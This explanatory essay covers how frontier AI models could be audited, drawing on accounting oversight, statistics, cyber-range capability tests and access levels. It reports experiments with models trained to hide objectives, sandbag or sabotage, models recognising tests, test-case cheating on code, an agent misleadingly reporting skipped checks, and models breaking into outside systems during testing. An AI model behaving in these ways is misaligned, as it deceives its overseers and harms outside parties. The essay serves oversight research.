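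A new FTC order in 2020 brought in a new assessor, Protiviti. In its first assessment, Protiviti reported gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy improvements, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, but the public version left out the specifics. The order also requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally every quarter. The FTC must approve the assessor, but it was supposed to do that under the old order too.

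### What accountants did after Enron

The energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after publishing false accounts that their auditor had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to a committee of its independent directors, but companies still pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this.

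The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky, and examine the evidence behind them. The most serious finding, called a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report how often inspectors found one:

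| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In 2023, two decades after the reform, the four biggest firms still lacked enough evidence in a quarter of the audits inspected. Inspectors around the world found fault with 35% of the audits they examined at large international audit networks in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026).

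The auditing industry replies that a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. By the figures above, about 39 of those audits were deficient, so most of the poorly supported opinions may well have been right, although companies only correct errors that somebody finds. The deficiency rate is still useful because it measures how thoroughly auditors checked, which readers can't otherwise see. Neither New York's hiring law nor the EU's platform rules created an inspection body that publishes anything similar.

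The sharp improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The earlier trend pointed to a combined rate of 14% to 17% for the four biggest firms, about twice the published figure. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB had dated all four firms' previous reports on the same day, but it dated these over nine weeks, with EY's last. Kramer suspects that the board removed some of its inspectors' findings after firms objected. He admits this is speculation, and the law keeps the relevant records secret.

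The PCAOB's chair also plans to shift inspections toward each audit firm's quality-control system and use individual audits mainly to confirm that the system works, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. This could reveal more about how a firm operates, but PwC's experience at Facebook is a reason for caution, because a company can have a good system on paper while nobody checks what happens in practice.

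### Would strict independence exclude the experts?

Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do so while working at or for an AI company. If a law barred everyone with such ties, the remaining auditors might be good at checking records but unable to tell whether a model was hiding an ability. Even if they were honest, they could miss more than lenient auditors who understood the system.

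The EU tries to get around this by letting auditors hire outside specialists. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, worry that this creates a new dependence. A specialist who wants more work from a big accounting firm has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, and the firm could suppress any that are reported. The big firms may also have conflicts of interest. The EU's final rules, unlike the draft, state that auditing a platform's financial accounts doesn't disqualify a firm from auditing its compliance. A firm doing both audits could risk both contracts by giving an unfavourable compliance report.

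The scarcity argument is a strong objection to banning auditors with past ties, but a weak one to changing who chooses and pays the auditor. The Gujarat reform let all certified auditors apply, and they offered to do more audits than the researchers needed, partly because the pay was better. The reform made the same pool of auditors report more honestly. Expertise also doesn't guarantee a good audit. PwC is one of the world's largest accounting firms, and Facebook (2013) told the FTC that its first assessment rested on an "exhaustive" examination. But even a thorough check against Facebook's own criteria couldn't show whether those criteria protected users.

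A narrower rule would probably be enough for past ties. A former OpenAI researcher could stay out of audits of OpenAI but still audit other developers, though Google might reasonably object to a rival's former employee reading its files. Past ties will also be a problem for inspectors. The PCAOB's chair and his chief of staff both used to work for EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stepped aside from decisions about EY's report.

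Experts with no ties to the industry may be too few to carry out every audit, but they could recheck a sample. In the Gujarat study, engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' factory readings, and the auditors did not know in advance which ones would be repeated.

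## Can auditors test behaviour that was never specified?

Auditors can test a general-purpose AI model only against a written definition of acceptable behaviour, and nobody has written a precise one for most of what the model does. Testing can still show that a model is able to do something dangerous, and it can put an upper bound on how often the model plausibly fails at tasks like the ones tested. It can't show that the model will behave well in uses nobody thought of.

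### Why there is no specification

An engineer who tests a lift can look up the weight it has to carry. New York's law similarly gives auditors of hiring tools a formula for one output. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, partly because it has no fixed list of uses. The same model might draft contracts, answer medical questions and operate other software, and people find new uses for it after release. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check. In real workplaces, goals change along the way and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good, in which case an auditor has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

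Developers also don't write a model's behaviour line by line. They train it to predict text, train it further to be useful, and then find out what it can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which stage of progress. He expects the next models to have further "transformative capabilities", but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

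OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. These documents rely heavily on ordinary words such as "honest", which have no agreed measure. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to run 50 checks on a piece of software. The agent can't get three of them to work, skips them, and reports that every check it ran passed. The report is true, but the user will probably think the software passed all 50. Whether the agent was dishonest depends on the definition of honesty. "Acceptable risk" is even harder to measure, because it also requires a value judgment about how much risk to accept.

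In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko reported that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves.

### Three ways to audit honesty

Suppose a developer claims its model is honest, and an auditor reads 1,000 of the model's conversations. In 10 of them, the model states something it had already worked out was false. In another 40, it states nothing false but leaves out something the user plainly needed to know.

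The auditor could adopt the developer's definition. If that definition covers only false statements, the model was dishonest in 1% of conversations. A second auditor would probably get a similar figure, so the number is fairly reliable, but it has the same weakness as the EU audits that used the platforms' own definitions. The figure is more useful if the developer fixed the definition before anyone saw the results and the auditor prints the definition next to it.

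The auditor could instead write a broader definition that includes misleading omissions, which is closer to what users care about and gives 5%. But another auditor might choose a different definition and get 3% or 8%, so readers couldn't compare two companies with different auditors. The developer could also dispute the definition, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to pick a lenient one.

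Finally, the auditor could leave honesty undefined and check only the developer's process: whether it tested for honesty, recorded the results and acted on bad ones. The auditor can reach a firm conclusion if the audit team knows enough about the work it is checking. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Even then, a developer could pass whether its model misled users in 0.1% of conversations or in 5%.

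An auditor could report both the 1% and the 5% figures, with the definition behind each and an account of the developer's process. Readers would learn more from that than from any single verdict on whether the model is "honest".

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Once somebody has fixed a definition, the auditor can count failures. Suppose the auditor runs *n* tests and finds none. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

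(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, which gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a model that people use a billion times a day, it gives the following results.

| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
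| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound means that if the model failed more often than 3 times in 10,000, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 10,000 clean tests. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. Whether the bound is good enough depends on the failure, because 300,000 pieces of dangerous medical advice a day would be far more serious than 300,000 clumsy recipes.

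Even these bounds hold only if the tests are independent, the auditor notices every failure, and the tests are a random sample of real use. Real audits can easily break all three conditions. An auditor might write 100 scenarios and have software produce 100 variations of each. If the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the auditor effectively has 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. If the auditor's grading software misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

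New uses cause a bigger problem. Suppose a model passed all 10,000 tests covering everything people did with it last year, but 1% of this year's use is of a new kind. The tests provide no direct evidence about that 1%. In the worst case, the model fails every time there, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%, or more than 10 million failures a day.

The sampling assumption fails for people who are trying to cause harm, because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of finding none that work. An attacker studies the refusals, rewords the request and tries again, and can then reuse a prompt that works or post it online. For everyone who copies it, the failure rate could be close to 100%. Auditors can hire people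 to attack the model in the same way. If those attacks fail, that is more reassuring than 10,000 random prompts, but it doesn't translate into a failure rate, because the attacks aren't a sample of ordinary use.

One way to satisfy the assumption is to randomly sample past user conversations. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour without it detecting them, since models can recognise tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, was not convinced by random sampling because it doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, because a random sample of October's conversations can support a claim about October, but users might do something else in November.

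### Proving that a model can

A single success proves that a model can do something, but failures never prove that it can't. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before and after release, contains the clearest recent example of outsiders corroborating a claim that a model can do something. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. AISI deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. The security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

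The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login credentials. Their goal was to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI gave them this objective and nothing else. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

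| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical", the top tier of its safety framework, for hacking ability. OpenAI says a model can reach that tier in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they are relevant to the second way in particular.

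This is strong evidence, because AISI used its own network and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. That implies a success rate of at least 78% on that network, at 95% confidence. The doubts are mostly about the network itself. It had automated defences but no security staff, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A strict reader could therefore question whether the target was "hardened" and whether the attack ran from start to finish. OpenAI's threshold defines neither term precisely, so AISI had to use its judgment even on this relatively concrete claim.

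Evidence on the other route to "Critical" is more mixed. The AI security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" ones. That doesn't contradict AISI, since a model can meet OpenAI's threshold by either route.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which was the right way to find out what the models can do. But the result doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop a criminal using the public version. AISI confirmed that the danger OpenAI described is real, but it would be much harder for an auditor to confirm that OpenAI has it under control.

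Developers can write their rules to allow for the asymmetry. Before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it stepped up testing of its safeguards. Under a rule like this, the developer takes precautions unless it can show that the model is not dangerous. An auditor then only has to confirm that the evidence of safety is missing, which is far easier than confirming that the danger is absent.

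### How hard did the tester try?

A capability score depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model. According to Thesis9, AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, different prompting or more tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", even for the models that won every time.

The token budget can decide a test's result. AISI also tracks how long a cybersecurity task models can complete on their own, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated this trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many. Its quickest run cost $50, which suggests roughly 22 million tokens if the price per token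 was the same. With the 2.5-million limit, AISI would probably have recorded no successes in 12 runs, and a careless reader would have concluded that the model couldn't complete Zero Energy.

Test results also depend on the number of attempts. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. At that success rate, a tester who made one attempt would see it fail 70% of the time, and a tester who made three would see only failures about a third of the time.

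AISI also plotted how many of the 32 steps each model completed against the number of tokens it had used, up to 100 million. An auditor would learn more from a curve like this than from a single score. If the curve has been flat for a long time, giving the model more tokens in the same set-up probably won't help it much. If the curve is still rising when the token budget runs out, the auditor has no basis for saying what the model can't do.

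A large developer could afford more runs. At $168 each, the 300 clean runs needed for a 1% bound would cost about $50,000, and a 0.1% bound would cost about $500,000. But all those runs would use one set-up, so they wouldn't cover an attacker who had better software around the model or who helped it when it got stuck. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. METR, a research group, measures how long a human programmer would need for the hardest tasks a model can manage. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that it might fail. If Anthropic had claimed that the model couldn't handle tasks longer than 24 hours, METR's data could not have confirmed or refuted the claim.

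Harder tests take a long time to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the test, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. An auditor who reuses last year's tests could easily find that new models solve them too.

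This is a problem when the company pays the auditor, because a developer that wants to hear "the model cannot do this" is most likely to get that answer from an auditor who makes only a few attempts on a small budget. The auditor wouldn't have to falsify anything. Readers could tell how limited the testing was only if the report stated the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and who made them.

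### Could one number replace the definitions?

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a shared measure that avoids most questions of definition. OpenAI wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not exceed it until their ability to understand and monitor their models reached a certain milestone.

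A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero, but real text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score.

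Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He also argues that perplexity has stayed informative while ordinary benchmarks go out of date, since the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4.

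This measure would suit an audit because nobody has to define honesty or list the model's uses, and an auditor with the model and the test text could recalculate the number. Outsiders can't currently do this, because OpenAI's published figures are for its private codebase.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The biggest is that it measures only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. This can make a model much more capable without changing the loss.

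IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" proposal, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
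| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers didn't intend, so the limit might make models harder to trust.

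Comparing developers is also difficult. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan says only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the developers would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

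Lower perplexity also does not guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. On a set of two-choice questions, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a loss of 0.33. A model that is right 92% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a worse loss, 0.55, because confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

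Kaplan's figures are a convincing case against using perplexity alone, but Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, want to use it alongside other evaluations. Pachocki also listed its neglect of later training among its weaknesses. Kaplan prefers a combination of checks, including capability benchmarks run after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. His benchmarks would need constant replacement, as METR's and AISI's tests did. An auditor would probably want both perplexity and benchmarks, since a large fall in loss could mean the existing benchmarks will soon be too easy.

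The bigger gap in OpenAI's proposal is the milestone. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki did not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman suggest that the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor a model, and they concede that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. An auditor could check to two decimal places whether a developer had reached the limit, but would then have to decide, without a definition of "good enough", whether the developer's monitoring justified going past it.

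### Accountants use judgment too

Defenders of AI audits can reply that auditors could perhaps judge whether an AI is "honest", because auditors in other fields already apply open-ended standards. Accountants decide whether a company's figures are right "in all material respects" and whether it is likely to stay in business for the next year, and neither judgment follows a formula. Deloitte decided for itself that Zalando had missed the EU's deadline of "without undue delay".

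This reply is partly right. A vague word doesn't make an audit impossible, and auditors who waited for a perfect definition of honesty would never audit it. But accountants have guidance that AI auditors mostly lack. Accountants, courts and regulators have argued for decades over what counts as material, and many accountants now start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. AI auditors could develop similar guidance. The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors are an early example, since they give auditors a benchmark that the platforms didn't write.

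Accountants also find out about some of their mistakes. If a company goes bankrupt six months after its auditor found no reason to doubt its survival, the bankruptcy is public. A user whose AI agent skipped three checks may never notice, and even if the software fails later, she may not connect the failure to the agent's report. Without that feedback, AI auditors could go on using a bad definition for years.

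The comparison with accounting is weakest on evidence. Most of an accountant's work concerns a finished year, so they can sample from a list of transactions. "The model is honest" is also a claim about conversations that haven't happened yet, some of them in uses that don't exist yet. An experienced auditor can use judgment to decide whether skipping the three checks was dishonest, but not to replace observations that nobody has made.

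The closest AI equivalent to auditing a finished year would be checking a narrower claim about past behaviour. An auditor could randomly sample 10,000 conversations from October, apply a published definition of misleading the user, and report how many met it. The auditor could sign that result with some confidence if the developer handed over the conversations.

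## What can auditors conclude when developers hold the evidence?

Auditors can conclude only as much as the developer's evidence supports. Deeper access helps, but in experiments, auditors who could look inside a model still missed many of the flaws that researchers had planted in it.

### What the developer holds

A developer holds a model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the data it used to train them. It also has models it hasn't released, the results of its own tests, logs of how people use its models and what has gone wrong, and staff who know how it made its decisions. Which of these an auditor needs depends on the claim:

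| Kind of claim | Example | What the auditor needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Output statistic | "The model misled users in under 1% of October's conversations" | Complete usage logs |
| Process | "We followed our safety framework" | Internal test results, incident logs, interviews with staff |
| Capability | "The model cannot break into a company's network unaided" | The model with its safeguards off, permission to train it further, earlier test results |
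| Disposition | "The model does not deceive users" | Weights, training data, usage and incident logs |
| Adequacy | "Our safeguards keep the risk acceptable" | All of the above, for unreleased models too |

Auditors who see only a small sample of a developer's logs may miss rare incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation, all involving a test environment run by Irregular. The earliest dated from April, according to Fortune (2026), and one of the models was an internal research model that the public couldn't use.

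If each incident was a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 89,000. In practice, the auditor would need software to search the whole log and some way to confirm that the log was complete.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) divide auditors' access into levels. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the auditor train it further. "Outside-the-box" access is a separate category that covers documents, code, training data and internal test results.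 An auditor can have it without seeing the weights.

One argument against relying on black-box access is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Another is that a developer that knows the tests can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

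Queries also don't reveal which part of a product produced the answer. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a weapon, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the model's answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer. This often produces gibberish that gets the forbidden answer but that no human tester would have tried. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back.

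Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might change its answers to suit the user's politics. An auditor with only black-box access can collect examples in which it doesn't. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the model's internal activity represents the user's politics at all. Finding no sign of this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers, though how strong would depend on the quality of the auditor's tools.

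Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditor had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that external researchers are often limited to black-box access and that AI companies are increasingly restrictive about their data and model designs.

### What each kind of access can test

Cen and Alur are more favourable to black-box access, which they consider the minimum for a meaningful audit. Training data alone can't settle how a model behaves, because the same data can produce very different models. The training procedure alone can't settle it either, but it can reveal bad decisions. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which spread posts that made people angry. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public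 learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weighting might have questioned it much earlier.

Only the trained model provides evidence about the specific system under audit, but querying it can't show what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice.

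One approach treats an audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a rule says that a model may mislead users in at most 1% of conversations, and the true rate is 3%. If the auditor presumes compliance and the developer hands over only 50 conversations, the auditor must find at least three misleading ones to reject that presumption at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor has an 81% chance of finding fewer, and the developer then passes. With 2,000 conversations, the auditor would almost certainly detect the violation. When the auditor presumes compliance, a developer that breaks the rule therefore benefits from handing over as little evidence as possible.

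If auditors presume non-compliance until a developer proves otherwise, the incentive reverses, and a compliant developer has a reason to share more evidence. Fifty conversations can't prove that the failure rate is below 1%, because even with no failures the upper bound is about 6%. A developer whose true rate is 0.3% would want to hand over 2,000 conversations, since it would then have about a 99% chance of passing.

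New York's hiring law doesn't specify which presumption applies. Its rules call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but as Cen and Alur point out, a result is significant only when it rejects the presumption. If the auditor presumes a tool is fair and it really is, more data won't produce a significant result.

### The model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on access, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to have a secret goal and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it.

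Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers gave Claude the goal of pleasing reward models even where users would want something else. According to VentureBeat, they invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of the training. Claude first learned about the biases from invented documents. The researchers then trained it to exploit them, using example answers and reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained it to hide the goal under questioning. According to one of the invented biases, which suited this last stage, reward models gave terrible scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.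 Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the project took several months.

Three of the teams got the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only query the model through an API, the interface software developers use, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks spoke of human teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

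One successful method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned not to reveal its hidden goal when answering as the assistant, but it sometimes did so when writing as the user. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Some patterns connected with the hidden goal appeared even when the questions were innocuous.

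The experiment is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only the API. The other three teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of these mattered. The training data was probably more useful than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers had trained the model on descriptions of the biases. A model that picked up a bad goal by accident might have no such descriptions in its data.

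### Later versions of the experiment

Anthropic repeated the experiment with AI agents as the auditors. An agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the data search and the internal tools were key to finding the goal, which suggests that both helped the human teams too. Anthropic warned that the results may be unrepresentative because it had developed and tested the agent on the same puzzle.

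Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Making the model write the user's message almost never worked on the new version, whereas it had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts on the original. They found one internal pattern that was active when the model exploited various biases, but they didn't ask any teams to audit the model, so they don't know whether an auditor would have noticed it.

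A larger comparison complicates the case for white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent then investigated every model, and the researchers counted it as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the most effective training against confessing.

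The agent often had useful evidence but didn't use it well. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A white-box tool pointed to programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent or an experienced human team might make better use of the same tools.

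The best black-box tool also requires the auditor to send raw text without the usual division between user and assistant, which a chat window doesn't allow. For a closed model, the developer has to permit this, so "black-box access" can mean quite different things in two audit reports.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team with access to models' internal activity couldn't reliably distinguish harmless models from ones that hid their abilities. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set an easier task, because the models trained to sabotage Anthropic had not been trained to hide what they did. A person working with an AI agent identified all three of these models and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

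Queries alone can work very well on a simpler system. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test on models that predict outcomes such as a patient's death. Researchers planted flaws in the models, including eight that reversed the effect of an input such as age. An AI auditor found seven of the eight in all three of its attempts. The one it missed every time changed the affected patients' predictions the least. These models take a fixed list of inputs, so an auditor can vary them one at a time, but nobody can do that with every possible conversation.

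### How realistic is a planted flaw?

Researchers plant flaws so they can check whether an auditor got the right answer, but a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural flaw may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, which may make the flaw harder to find, because a model that decided to underperform by itself might reason about it in writing that an auditor could read.

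*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the way researchers plant the flaw matters a lot. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of those models with a tool that shows which words a model favours partway through its computation. The tool revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept their general abilities, and its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. A planting method that damages those abilities can therefore make a good auditing tool look useless.

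Tests with planted flaws do show how little a clean audit might mean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor detects 58% of hidden objectives, the best average in *AuditBench*, a clean audit lowers that chance to 4.5%. For the hardest group of models in that study, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean audit lowers the chance only to 8%. Nobody knows whether either rate applies to natural flaws in frontier models.

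### Is silence bad news?

Economists have an argument that companies will reveal their evidence voluntarily. Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can either publish its true score or say nothing. If readers assume that silent developers scored 50, the average, every developer above 50 will publish. The remaining developers then average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until all but the worst developer have published, and readers rightly treat silence as a sign of a low score.

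Unravelling, in which developers disclose results because readers would treat silence as a bad sign, requires that readers know the developer has a result, understand it and act on it. It also requires that developers can't lie about the result and that the act of publishing it doesn't disadvantage them. Most of these conditions don't hold for frontier AI.

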